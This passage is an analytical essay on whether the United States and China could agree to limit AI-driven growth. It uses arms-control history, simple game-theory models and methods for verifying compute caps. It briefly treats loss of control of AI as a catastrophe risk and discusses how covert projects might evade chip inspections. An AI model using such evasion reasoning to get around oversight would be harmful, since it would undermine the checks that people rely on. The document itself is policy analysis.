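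The naval treaty needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty considered inspections "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and checking the size of their guns. Coe and Vaynman credit the treaty and its successor with holding back naval competition until the mid-1930s. The same powers could not agree to limit armies or aircraft, partly because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers.

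The treaty had two weaknesses that an AI deal might share. First, it shifted the naval race to cruisers, which the powers did not limit until the London treaty of 1930. A cap on training compute might similarly lead countries to spend more on robots. Second, the ratio fixed Japan in an inferior position that many of its naval officers resented. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, the limits ended in 1936, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

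Still, the United States agreed to stop a battleship race it could have won. Battleships earned no income, so limiting them saved money, whereas limiting AI would also cost both countries income.

### A limit before the rival had the weapon

In 1946, the United States had about nine atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. That March, an American government report, largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. No country would be allowed to run such a plant itself, so none could pass off a bomb factory as a power station.

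Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations in June. He added swift punishment for violators, which he insisted no country should be able to veto. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the system of control was working.

Five days later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which all countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy any they had, and then discuss controls. Under Baruch's version, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. Even if both sides had honoured a deal, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb.

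The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and by 1948 the talks were deadlocked. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The two countries did not limit their long-range nuclear weapons until 1972, when their forces were roughly equal.

BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* concludes, more hopefully, that a government can adopt a radical proposal as official policy if a technology is disruptive enough and world politics already seems in crisis. By 1946 the world had also seen what the bomb did to two cities, and a future technology might give no such warning. But the Baruch Plan still failed, even though it was official policy in the stronger country. If the United States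 were well ahead in AI, China might likewise see an American offer to stop as a way to keep China behind.

### A rough yearly rate

The table can give a yearly rate. Adding the "Years" column for successes and failures gives 167 years during which a proposal was waiting for a result. Nine deals in 167 years is 5.4% a year. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of at least one deal in nine years is

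1 − (1 − *p*)^9

The question in the previous section covers the nine years from 2027 to 2035. A rate of 5.4% a year gives a 39% chance over that period.

That figure is probably too high. Two of the nine successes would fail the test that a limit must place a real restriction on the main rivals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the existing nuclear powers free to keep building weapons, and the Moscow Treaty mostly formalized cuts both presidents already planned. Without those two, the rate is 4.2% a year, or 32% over nine years. The table also probably misses some obscure failures, which are harder to find than famous ones. On the other hand, it omits some successes, such as the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. A fuller calculation could start from Kreps's dataset *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, which covers agreements proposed since 1945, whether or not they took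 effect.

The choice of reference class matters much more than these corrections.

| Reference class | Deals | Years counted | Yearly rate | Chance over nine years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals in the table | 9 | 167 | 5.4% | 39% |
| Proposals to limit the rivals' main strategic weapons | 5 | 55 | 9.1% | 58% |
| First limit on strategic arms between two nuclear rivals | 1 | 88 | 1.1% | 10% |
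| Limit on general economic capacity | 0 | 114 | 0.9% | 7–8% |

The second row covers the battleship proposals, the Baruch Plan and every attempt to limit long-range nuclear forces. It has the highest rate, mainly because the United States and Russia kept renewing a bargain they first struck in 1972. The United States and China have no such bargain.

The third row leaves out renewals. It counts one deal in 26 years for the United States and the Soviet Union (from the Baruch Plan to SALT I) and none in 62 years for the United States and China (from China's first nuclear test in 1964 to 2026). Including other pairs would lower the rate further. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* points out that nine countries have nuclear weapons, but only the United States and Russia have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals.

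The last row has no successes, but a rate of zero would be too confident, because something that has never happened may still be possible. A common alternative is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a success in the next year as 1 in *n* + 2 after *n* years without one. Counting from 1912, as in the table, gives 1 in 116. With no successes to count, the estimate depends heavily on the starting date, which is arbitrary. Counting from 1800 would halve the nine-year chance to about 4%.

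The first two rows also count only the years when a serious proposal was open, so they give the chance of a deal if one government makes such an offer and keeps it open for nine years. The last two rows give the chance whether or not anyone makes an offer, because they count every year, including the many in which nobody proposed anything.

### Has any deal capped a main source of economic growth?

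No voluntary agreement between rival great powers has limited a technology that was important to both military power and economic growth. Rivals have agreed to limit battleships, long-range missiles and germ weapons, but these contributed almost nothing to civilian output. Nuclear power had more economic promise, and the Baruch Plan would have put it under international control, but the plan failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded partly because it promised its members access to civilian nuclear technology.

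Coe and Vaynman mention a deal that might have solved the problem of verifying limits on armies between the world wars. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Any truck would then have been a violation, so spies could have spotted cheating without having to tell an army truck from a farmer's. But the ban would have deprived the powers' economies of cars and trucks. A total ban on advanced AI would also make cheating easier to spot, but it would sacrifice the technology's economic value. Plan A's looser limit would sacrifice much less of that value.

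Victors have imposed such limits on a defeated enemy. In March 1946, the Allies agreed to hold German industry to about half its 1938 level and capped steel production at 5.8 million tons a year, so that Germany could not rearm. Britain and the United States had armies in Germany and could have enforced these limits, but they raised them the next year because the limits were too expensive to keep and Europe needed German goods to recover.

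In climate policy, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, which at the time meant limiting much of their industrial activity. Before the negotiations had finished, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries such as China or seriously harmed the American economy. Most rich countries ratified the protocol, so governments will sometimes accept a limit that might slow growth. But the United States, which had the largest economy, never ratified it and would not accept such a limit while a future rival was exempt.

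### Which cases resemble AI?

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed past attempts at arms control and argued that success depends on how much governments want a limit and whether they can make it work. Governments are more willing to give up a weapon that seems horrible and has little military value, a description that fits poison gas fairly well. AI that could multiply a country's output and arsenal would have enormous military value, and AI has not yet caused anything as horrifying as the bombing of Hiroshima.

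Researchers disagree about whether nuclear arms control is a good model. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, rely on it because the dangers are comparable and it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers learning to check each other. Those are good reasons to study nuclear treaties, but not to take a base rate from them, because choosing the field with the best record of verified deals will make the next deal look more likely than it is. Fujimoto and Benz also acknowledge that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

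Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, and both are so widespread that inspectors would see many other secrets. Anti-satellite weapons had the same problem, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times to limit these weapons, while reaching deals on missiles in the same period. Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that make military AI recognisable. This could make AI safer, but it would not slow growth.

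Their argument is strongest against limits on what AI does. A cap on large data centres looks more like the battleship treaty, since the buildings are big, expensive and slow to put up. One difference is that a government could see a rival building a battleship and know what it was for, while the same data centre could serve hospitals and design missiles on the same day.

The Cold War offers a more encouraging precedent. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted other countries far more than it restricted them. An AI agreement that kept everyone else well behind the United States and China might appeal to both for the same reason. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and advantage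 from the ABM Treaty, so a government can agree to a limit and still hope to gain from it.

Recent writers have used this history to argue for opposite policies. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues against a deal and emphasises that the United States and China are investing so heavily because AI could greatly increase a state's power. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) argues that the two countries should copy Cold War détente, but in June Ferguson saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between them.

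For a US–China limit on AI-driven growth, the 10% in the third row is a better starting point than the 39% in the first, because it covers comparable rivals and allows for years in which neither makes an offer. There is no precedent for capping a main source of growth, which is a reason to go lower. If either government formally proposed a numerical cap and the other agreed to negotiate, the 39% would become the better starting point.

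## When would each power gain from agreeing?

A government has reason to accept a limit on growth if it expects to do better under the limit than in a race. A small model can show which beliefs would lead a government to expect this. All the numbers are invented, so the model illustrates how the incentives work but can't measure their strength.

Two countries, a leader and a laggard, choose between a race and a deal that limits both. Each values the possible outcomes as follows.

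| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| It wins the race and dominates its rival | 1 |
| Its rival wins and dominates it | 0 |
| The race ends in catastrophe for both, such as nuclear war or AI that escapes human control | 0 |
| Both keep a stable deal | 0.594 |

The last figure assumes that a shared world is worth 0.6 and that even slower growth carries a 1% risk of catastrophe (0.6 × 0.99). If *c* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is a country's chance of winning a race that doesn't, then racing is worth

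*p* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 0.7. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.63 to the leader, so it races. With a 20% risk, racing is worth 0.56, so it prefers the deal. The leader switches at a risk of about 15%. The laggard, with a 0.3 chance of winning, can expect at most 0.3 from a race, so it prefers the deal at any level of risk, and only the leader needs persuading.

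The next table gives the risk of catastrophe above which the leader prefers a deal.

| Leader's chance of winning | Deal worth 0.45 | Deal worth 0.594 | Deal worth 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | Any risk | Any risk |
| 0.6 | 25% | 1% | Any risk |
| 0.7 | 36% | 15% | Any risk |
| 0.8 | 44% | 26% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 34% | 17% |

A leader that lowered its estimate of its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.6 would accept the 0.594 deal at almost any level of AI risk, even if it had not become more afraid of AI. The value of the deal matters about as much as the estimated chance of winning. Plan A tries to raise that value by letting output keep growing very fast.

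The model also assumes that the winner dominates the loser, which many experts doubt. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures for OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (2026) and found no consensus on how AI would affect the balance of power. They give one example of how AI might overturn it. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, that research would make a century of progress in ten years, and submarines the United States is now building could become easy to find before the last of them entered service. A country that relied on hidden submarines to deter a nuclear attack would then be in serious trouble.

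If nuclear deterrence held regardless of who won, a race would look more like ordinary economic competition. Suppose both powers became rich, with the winner getting 0.8 and the loser 0.6. The laggard would then accept the deal only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 10%, and the leader only if it exceeded 20%. A government that expects AI to bring neither domination nor disaster has little reason to give up growth, so doubting AI's power can keep a government out of a deal as easily as wanting to win can.

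### Is the race self-defeating?

So far the model assumes that both countries keep the deal. If one secretly races while the other holds back, the cheater wins unless there is a catastrophe, so cheating is worth 1 − *c* and the other country gets 0. Cheating is worth more than keeping the deal unless the risk of catastrophe exceeds 41%.

| Risk of catastrophe | What the two countries want |
|---|---|
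| Below 15% | The leader would rather race than make a deal |
| 15% to 41% | Both want a deal, but each would gain by cheating |
| Above 41% | Both want a deal, and neither would cheat if it trusted the other |

Game theorists call the middle row a prisoner's dilemma and the last row a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It assumes, as supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. On those assumptions, a rival would have good reason to attack a project to build it before the project was finished. Losing control of a system able to defeat every army would also be disastrous, and the rapid progress needed to build it would make control harder. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could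 overthrow their own country's democracy.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with a simple game. Each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, it can expect 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9. A deal could therefore survive considerable mistrust and fairly imperfect inspections.

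This result depends on the lone racer gaining little. If it got 11 instead of 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each country would race whatever it expected the other to do. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so they don't show that the real risks are high enough. In the invented model, three independent dangers of 16% each would push the total past 41%. But a president or party leader might not count the third danger, concentrated power at home, as a loss, since he could be the one holding it. The other two would then have to be about 23% each.

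They also assume that governments want security more than dominance. If a safe, shared world were worth 0.9, a leader with a 0.7 chance of winning would never prefer a race, and cheating would be worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe were below about 11%. The argument is persuasive for a government that mainly wants to survive, but much weaker for one that wants to lead the world.

Even a government that cares only about survival may race if it can't trust its rival. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with another example, in which the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build the system, with results just as bad for the United States. It therefore builds. A deal could change that decision only by cutting the 20% chance to below 10%.

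### Should the leader press its advantage?

Some influential Americans have argued that the United States should win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that countries with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). The same year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Also that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

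Racing makes most sense if the lead is large and secure. In the model, a leader with a 90% chance of winning would race even if it thought the risk of catastrophe was 30%. Holding back alone could also be ruinous. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has shaped much of this debate, thinks a country that delayed joining an economic explosion could face rivals 10, 100 and then 1,000 times its size, according to the summary of his 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. That is a strong reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't show that racing is better than a limit on both countries.

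A leader may also overestimate how secure its lead is. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, told Lawfare that neither country can assume it will have a substantial lead. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival whose spies can get into the project can steal enough to keep up, while a rival whose spies can't get in may bomb it. A leader could race safely only if its rival didn't understand the stakes, knew nothing about the project or expected to win. If the rival expected to win, the leader's advantage is probably small.

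The race might also have no visible endpoint. In that case, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the best strategy is to maintain a local advantage and work with the other side on shared problems. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, similarly wants the two countries to "compete like hell" within guardrails. In an interview republished by 80,000 Hours, he doubts that "grand bargains" can end their rivalry. An American government that thought this way would look for hotlines and rules on how AI is used, but probably would not offer to limit growth.

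### Could threats of sabotage replace a deal?

Rivals might also restrain each other by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any country that seeks AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

A rival would start with spying. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, openly hack the systems that cool or power a data centre and, as a last resort, bomb the building. The owner would struggle to stop all of this. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long, and hackers or disloyal employees could still get at it. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect a standoff "without lengthy treaty negotiations".

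They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium because, without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would keep working itself. They also warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. That fits the model, in which the leader races at any risk up to 15%.

Adding sabotage to the model makes racing less attractive. Suppose a sabotaged leader ends up with 0.4, because it has lost its data centres but nobody dominates it. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the leader prefers the deal once the chance of sabotage passes 16%. With no risk of catastrophe, a 35% chance of sabotage would be enough.

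But sabotage is a poor way to limit explosive growth in general. A rival might stop an intelligence explosion by disabling a few large data centres. To stop an industrial explosion, it would have to attack factories, mines and power stations across a whole country, which would mean open war. And if the sabotage is secret, the victim might blame bad luck and try again, since training runs often go wrong by accident.

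It's also unclear when a country should attack. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this situation with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. AI has no equivalent signal, and governments might have to rely on experts who disagree about whether a dangerous project is under way. A country could then attack too late, or start a war by attacking a harmless project.

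Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They think fear of sabotage would give countries a reason to accept inspections, and suggest formal understandings not to fortify data centres, much as the ABM Treaty restricted missile defences. The threat of sabotage could work against a deal if the laggard thought it could hold the leader back without making concessions. On balance the threat probably makes a deal more likely, because it changes the leader's calculation most.

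### Why a deal that suits both might still fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. The same question applies to an AI race. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, racing is worth 0.63 to the leader and 0.27 to the laggard, or 0.90 in total. An equal deal is worth 0.594 to each, or 1.188 in total. The leader would reject equal terms, but both would gain from a deal worth 0.75 to the leader and 0.43 to the laggard. Such a deal might give the leader a higher cap on compute, just as the United States and Britain got more battleship tonnage than Japan.

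One of Fearon's explanations is that each side has private information and a reason to exaggerate its strength. If both countries believe they have a 0.7 chance of winning, each will demand at least 0.63, and the total of at least 1.26 is more than any division of the deal can provide. This could easily happen between the United States and China. In July 2026 the critic of Plan A put the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, but noted that China leads in industrial robots, batteries and electricity. An American official might expect to win because of better AI, while a Chinese official might expect to win because of China's factories.

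Another explanation is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer fails because one side can't guarantee that it will keep the bargain once it is stronger. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power are especially dangerous. A declining country needs compensation for what its rival will later be able to take. The rising country may be unable to give that much in advance, and its promise to concede more later isn't credible, because by then it will be strong enough to break the promise. The declining country may therefore decide to fight, or race, while it still has the advantage.

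Explosive growth makes such shifts much faster. Suppose a deal limits two equal economies to 3% growth a year, and one of them secretly grows a tenth faster, at 3.3%. After five years, its economy is about 1.5% larger than its rival's. If the limit is 100% a year and one economy secretly grows at 110%, also a tenth faster, it is about 28% larger after five years, a lead that could matter in a war.

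Slow detection could be even more dangerous during an intelligence explosion. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues describe, three months of secret work would produce as much progress as two and a half years at today's pace. Each side may therefore refuse to sign, even if it expects inspectors to catch most violations eventually, because of what its rival could do before they noticed.

This problem complicates Shulman's advice on timing. In the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that a pause would do much more good once AI can automate research and threaten nuclear deterrence. Having two years instead of two months to make AI safe could then make an enormous difference, and clear evidence of danger would give politicians more support. He opposes voluntary pauses by companies, partly because an early pause could use up the chance of a later one. He sees a stronger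 case for binding international controls near what 80,000 Hours calls "crunch time".

Waiting would probably make governments more afraid, but it could also reveal who was winning. Suppose the perceived risk of catastrophe rises from 10% to 30% while the leading power's chance of winning, if catastrophe is avoided, rises from 70% to 90%. If only winning has value, racing is worth the same to that power in both cases (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63), because its better odds of winning offset the greater danger. Breaking a deal would also bring the largest reward late in a race. The best time for a deal may be after both governments have recognised the danger but before either is confident of victory, and that period could be short.

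### Who would gain from Plan A?

In a July 2026 newsletter essay, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the fear shared by the United States and China doesn't make Plan A a deal both would accept. The plan offers China access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. These terms give Beijing good reasons to accept and Washington reasons to refuse. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as an attempt at containment. Friedman points out that inspections can't solve this problem, because they reveal only compliance and can't show a country whether the terms are worth keeping.

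The objection is too strong if it means that no terms could suit both, since the uneven deal above leaves both better off. It is stronger as a claim about what happens later. According to Friedman, the plan's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Suppose that all of those cases lead back to a race, and that by then China has caught up, so the American chance of winning has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5. The deal is then worth

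0.52 × 0.594 + 0.48 × 0.5 × (1 − *c*)

to the United States. Racing at once is better unless the risk of catastrophe exceeds 33%, more than double the original 15%. If the United States could return to a race with its 0.7 chance intact, the threshold would stay at 15% however likely the collapse. The lost lead is what makes collapse so costly for the leader.

Plan A partly solves this by having both countries lose the data centres they built during the deal, but they would still know the algorithms they had shared. The leader might therefore agree to limit chips while refusing to publish its research, though that would make the deal less attractive to China.

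Replying to the critic who doubted that China expects to fall behind, one of Plan A's authors conceded that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but argued that the United States would then have more. The model supports this, since both countries prefer the 0.594 deal at any risk if each has a 0.5 chance of winning. The superpowers' first limits on long-range nuclear weapons also came when their forces were roughly equal. But this doesn't answer Friedman's related objection, because Plan A itself would help China catch up, and a leading country has little reason to give away its advantage to make a deal easier.

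Friedman also doubts that China would accept once it understood the danger. Its leaders might prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that came with foreign inspectors and weakened the Communist Party. In the model, a laggard facing a 10% risk of catastrophe would refuse only if the deal were worth less than 0.27, so these drawbacks would have to remove more than half of the deal's value. That seems unlikely if China expects to lose a race badly, but quite possible if it thinks it has an even chance of winning.

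The plan's arrangements for punishing a breach create another conflict of interest. If each side could destroy the other's data centres, the country whose economy depended less on them would lose less and could threaten more credibly. The critic of Plan A suggests this might be China. Friedman warns that with data centres so exposed, either country could be tempted to strike first in a crisis, because it would lose its own if it waited. He would start with narrow promises and concessions that each side could take back. Neither country would then have to risk its whole lead at once, which would reduce the commitment problem, but small steps may not slow growth in time.

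### Other countries

A deal between two countries is worth less if a third can win the race while they hold back. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this and the winner would dominate both. The deal's value then falls from 0.594 to 0.535, and the leader prefers to race unless the risk of catastrophe exceeds 24%. If the chance is 20%, that threshold rises to 32%. The United States and China would therefore want to keep advanced chips away from everyone else, or bring other likely competitors into the deal.

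Russia is unlikely to win the race, so it should welcome a limit on both leaders. But it would have reason to fear a deal that let those two pull ahead of everyone else. Katzke and Futerman think that an American bid for superintelligence could lead either China or Russia to consider a limited attack, and they note that Russian military planners have discussed limited nuclear strikes. Russia could therefore make a race more dangerous, which would push the leader towards a deal. It could also demand to join the talks, and adding a third party's conditions would slow them.

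Most countries have much less influence. The policy analyst interviewed in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (Reed 2026) expects countries without frontier models to bear the risks of AI while getting few of the benefits. These countries have good reasons to want a limit, but most have nothing to offer that the United States or China needs.

The countries that make advanced chips are an exception. Friedman names Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and expects them to bargain over security guarantees, access to technology and their share of the profits. They could join a deal and refuse to supply any country that broke it, or stay out and arm the members' competitors. A cap on chips would cost them sales, so they would probably want payment as well as protection.

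Taiwan also affects the leader's chance of winning. The United States depends on chips made there, within reach of the Chinese armed forces, and a war or blockade could cut off the supply. If that danger reduced the American chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.6, the United States would prefer the deal at any risk of catastrophe above 1%. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its own advanced chips because of this danger. New factories would protect its supply in a crisis but also make it more confident of winning a race, and so less willing to accept a limit.

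## Could each side check that the other was keeping the deal?

A deal that suits both countries can still fail if neither can tell whether the other is keeping it. Inspection is the obvious remedy, but rivals rarely agree to it. To explain why, Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors must see enough to catch cheating before the cheater benefits, but not so much that their own government could use what they learn to attack or outbuild the country they are visiting. If inspections can't meet both requirements, even countries that intend to comply won't reach a deal. Iraq, for example, had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed that the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

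In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, if inspections revealed whether a country was cheating and nothing else, two rivals could always make a deal, however quickly one of them could arm. Neither side would be weaker than it would be without a deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race. The prospects for an AI deal therefore depend heavily on what else inspectors would learn.

Inspections have to be more intrusive when the limited item is small, quick to make or easily mistaken for a civilian product. Coe and Vaynman cite warships as an easy case and cyber weapons as a hard one. AI resembles both, because inspectors can easily see a large data centre but not the programs running inside it. Inspections are also riskier for a country if the sites hold other secrets. China would probably risk more than the United States, because its government is more secretive, while companies own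 most American AI data centres and a free press reports on them.

For both countries, the most damaging leak might be of the technology. An inspector who could examine a training run closely enough to check it might also learn how to copy it. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their draft treaty. Plan A's rule that companies publish their research would leave less to steal. The plan would also move chips into dedicated sites, so inspectors would not need to enter military bases.

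AI makes the trade-off milder for limits on large data centres but more severe for most other limits. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) considers many checks workable but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A cap on robots would face a similar problem, because robots are small, numerous and mobile, and the same machine might assemble cars or missiles.

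### What inspectors would check

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, calls compute one of the most promising things to check, because advanced AI needs it. Inspectors would need to know what the declared data centres were doing and whether there were any undeclared ones.

| Target | Main methods | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Auditors at the few companies that design and make advanced chips | Export controls exist; joint audits do not |
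| Chip location | Sales records, government declarations, tracking features in chips | Records exist; no shared register |
| Declared data centres | Site visits, devices that record traffic between chips | Small pilots |
| Kind of work | Rerunning a sample of the declared work | Small pilots |
| Energy use | Power sensors, satellite images, fuel and grid data | Outsiders can already track large sites |
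| Hidden projects | Spies, staff interviews, whistleblowers | Spy agencies exist; no joint whistleblower scheme |

The most direct way to learn what chips are doing is to rerun some of their work. A network tap records the data that passes between the chips, and the owner declares which program produced it. Inspectors then choose a few segments of the data at random and rerun that program for those segments on chips they trust. If the results don't match the recording, the declaration was false. The inspectors' machines could be set up to report only whether the results matched, which would keep most of the owner's secrets safe.

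A small sample can be enough. If inspectors rerun 1% of all segments and a forbidden training run takes up 300 segments, the chance of finding at least one of those 300 is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This assumes the recording is complete and the comparison never misses a false declaration.

Electricity use can reveal large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a collection of public research, lists more than 500 clusters of AI chips and finds that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Some of the largest sites have their own gas-fired power plants, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Half a million H100 chips would use roughly 700 megawatts with cooling, as much as a good-sized power station produces, although newer chips can do the same work with less. Power use shows how big a site is and whether it is running,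 but reveals little about whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers.

The people involved in a hidden project may be the best source of information about it, since a large project needs engineers, builders and suppliers. Baker, Kulp and Marks propose combining whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence with checks built into chips and devices attached to them, so that one method can catch what another misses. They warn that many of these technologies have not yet been built or tested under pressure, and that the system would need safeguards against abuse.

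Current work on verification is still small in scale. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which uses network taps and reruns on a single rack of Nvidia chips. The company Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people attended a workshop to plan the field's next steps. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo lists things still to be built, including auditing tools that protect privacy and kits that would restrict existing data centres to running finished models.

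Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to be ready in one or two years. That may be about right for working devices, but it looks optimistic for a system that both governments would trust. Each government would have to make sure the other had not tampered with the equipment, and then install it across millions of chips.

### Why Plan A's authors think cheating would fail

Plan A estimates that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Astral Codex Ten puts the share of chips that the two countries could find at 98.5%. Most chips are in sites the size of small towns, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC would help to trace the rest. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so auditors could track new chips from the production line.

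They estimate that monitoring hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so this allows at least $31 to $310 per chip. The estimate seems plausible for taps and sensors that each serve many chips, but the pilots are too small to confirm it. In any case, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

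The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project in its scenario would have less than a 10% chance of success. To succeed, the project would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough to matter. In the scenario, a hidden Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research. The project would therefore have about 1/200 as much research compute as everyone else. These numbers are consistent with the 98.5% estimate if China owns about a sixth of the world's chips, or 33 million, since 1.5% of that is about 500,000.

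By the paper's estimate, the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with so little compute. It would also be competing with legal AI that kept improving. Coe and Vaynman argue similarly that limiting each side to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden bombs matter most when the other side has none. A Plan A co-author applied the same reasoning to AI in the discussion of *AI 2040*. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A, but might give it a large one if everyone else had dismantled their chip industry. Strict limits like MIRI's would therefore need better detection than Plan A's looser ones.

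The estimate of less than 10% is still a judgement. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

### Could better algorithms defeat the limits?

Counting chips works only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the required compute by two-thirds each year. If that continues, a hidden project could also use those methods and need fewer chips, especially if companies had to publish the methods.

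A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the hidden project has 1/200 of everyone else's research compute, its stock of chips never grows, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* each year. The project could then train whatever the others could have trained at the start after

ln 200 / ln *g*

years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years for the hidden project to catch up |
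|---|---|
| To a third (*g* = 3) | 5 |
| To a half (*g* = 2) | 8 |
| To two thirds (*g* = 1.5) | 13 |

In Plan A's scenario, an open race would have produced superintelligence about a year after the slowdown began, so the project would not have far to go from that starting point. Plan A's own model is more detailed, but the table suggests that the plan's margin of more than a decade depends on slowing algorithmic progress to about half its recent pace or less.

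The most important technical disagreement about Plan A is whether governments could do that. The plan would steer companies towards improving AI with more chips, which inspectors can count. It would also make them publish their research, in the hope that companies will have less incentive to look for better algorithms if they can't keep discoveries to themselves. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion replied that researchers had freely published many of AI's most important advances, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another reported that a Plan A co-author had accepted, on a podcast, that the plan would have to rely mostly on regulation.

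Regulators might not manage it. A critic in the same discussion imagined an Indian company publishing a harmless-looking paper about training data, with a method that turned out to make models smarter. By the time American officials worked out what had happened, companies in several countries would have copied it. He doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. If he is right, the hidden project in the table would need at most about ten years, just short of what Plan A requires. He would rather limit or destroy chips and the machines that make them, because governments are better at controlling physical objects.

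MIRI's draft would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its ban on research. But research needs far less space and equipment than a large data centre, so inspectors would have to watch it more closely. Under one proposal, the United States and China would permanently station officials in each other's laboratories. Coe and Vaynman expect governments to refuse that kind of access. It could also backfire, because if officials from both countries learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, either government could run it secretly, and counting chips would no longer protect the other.

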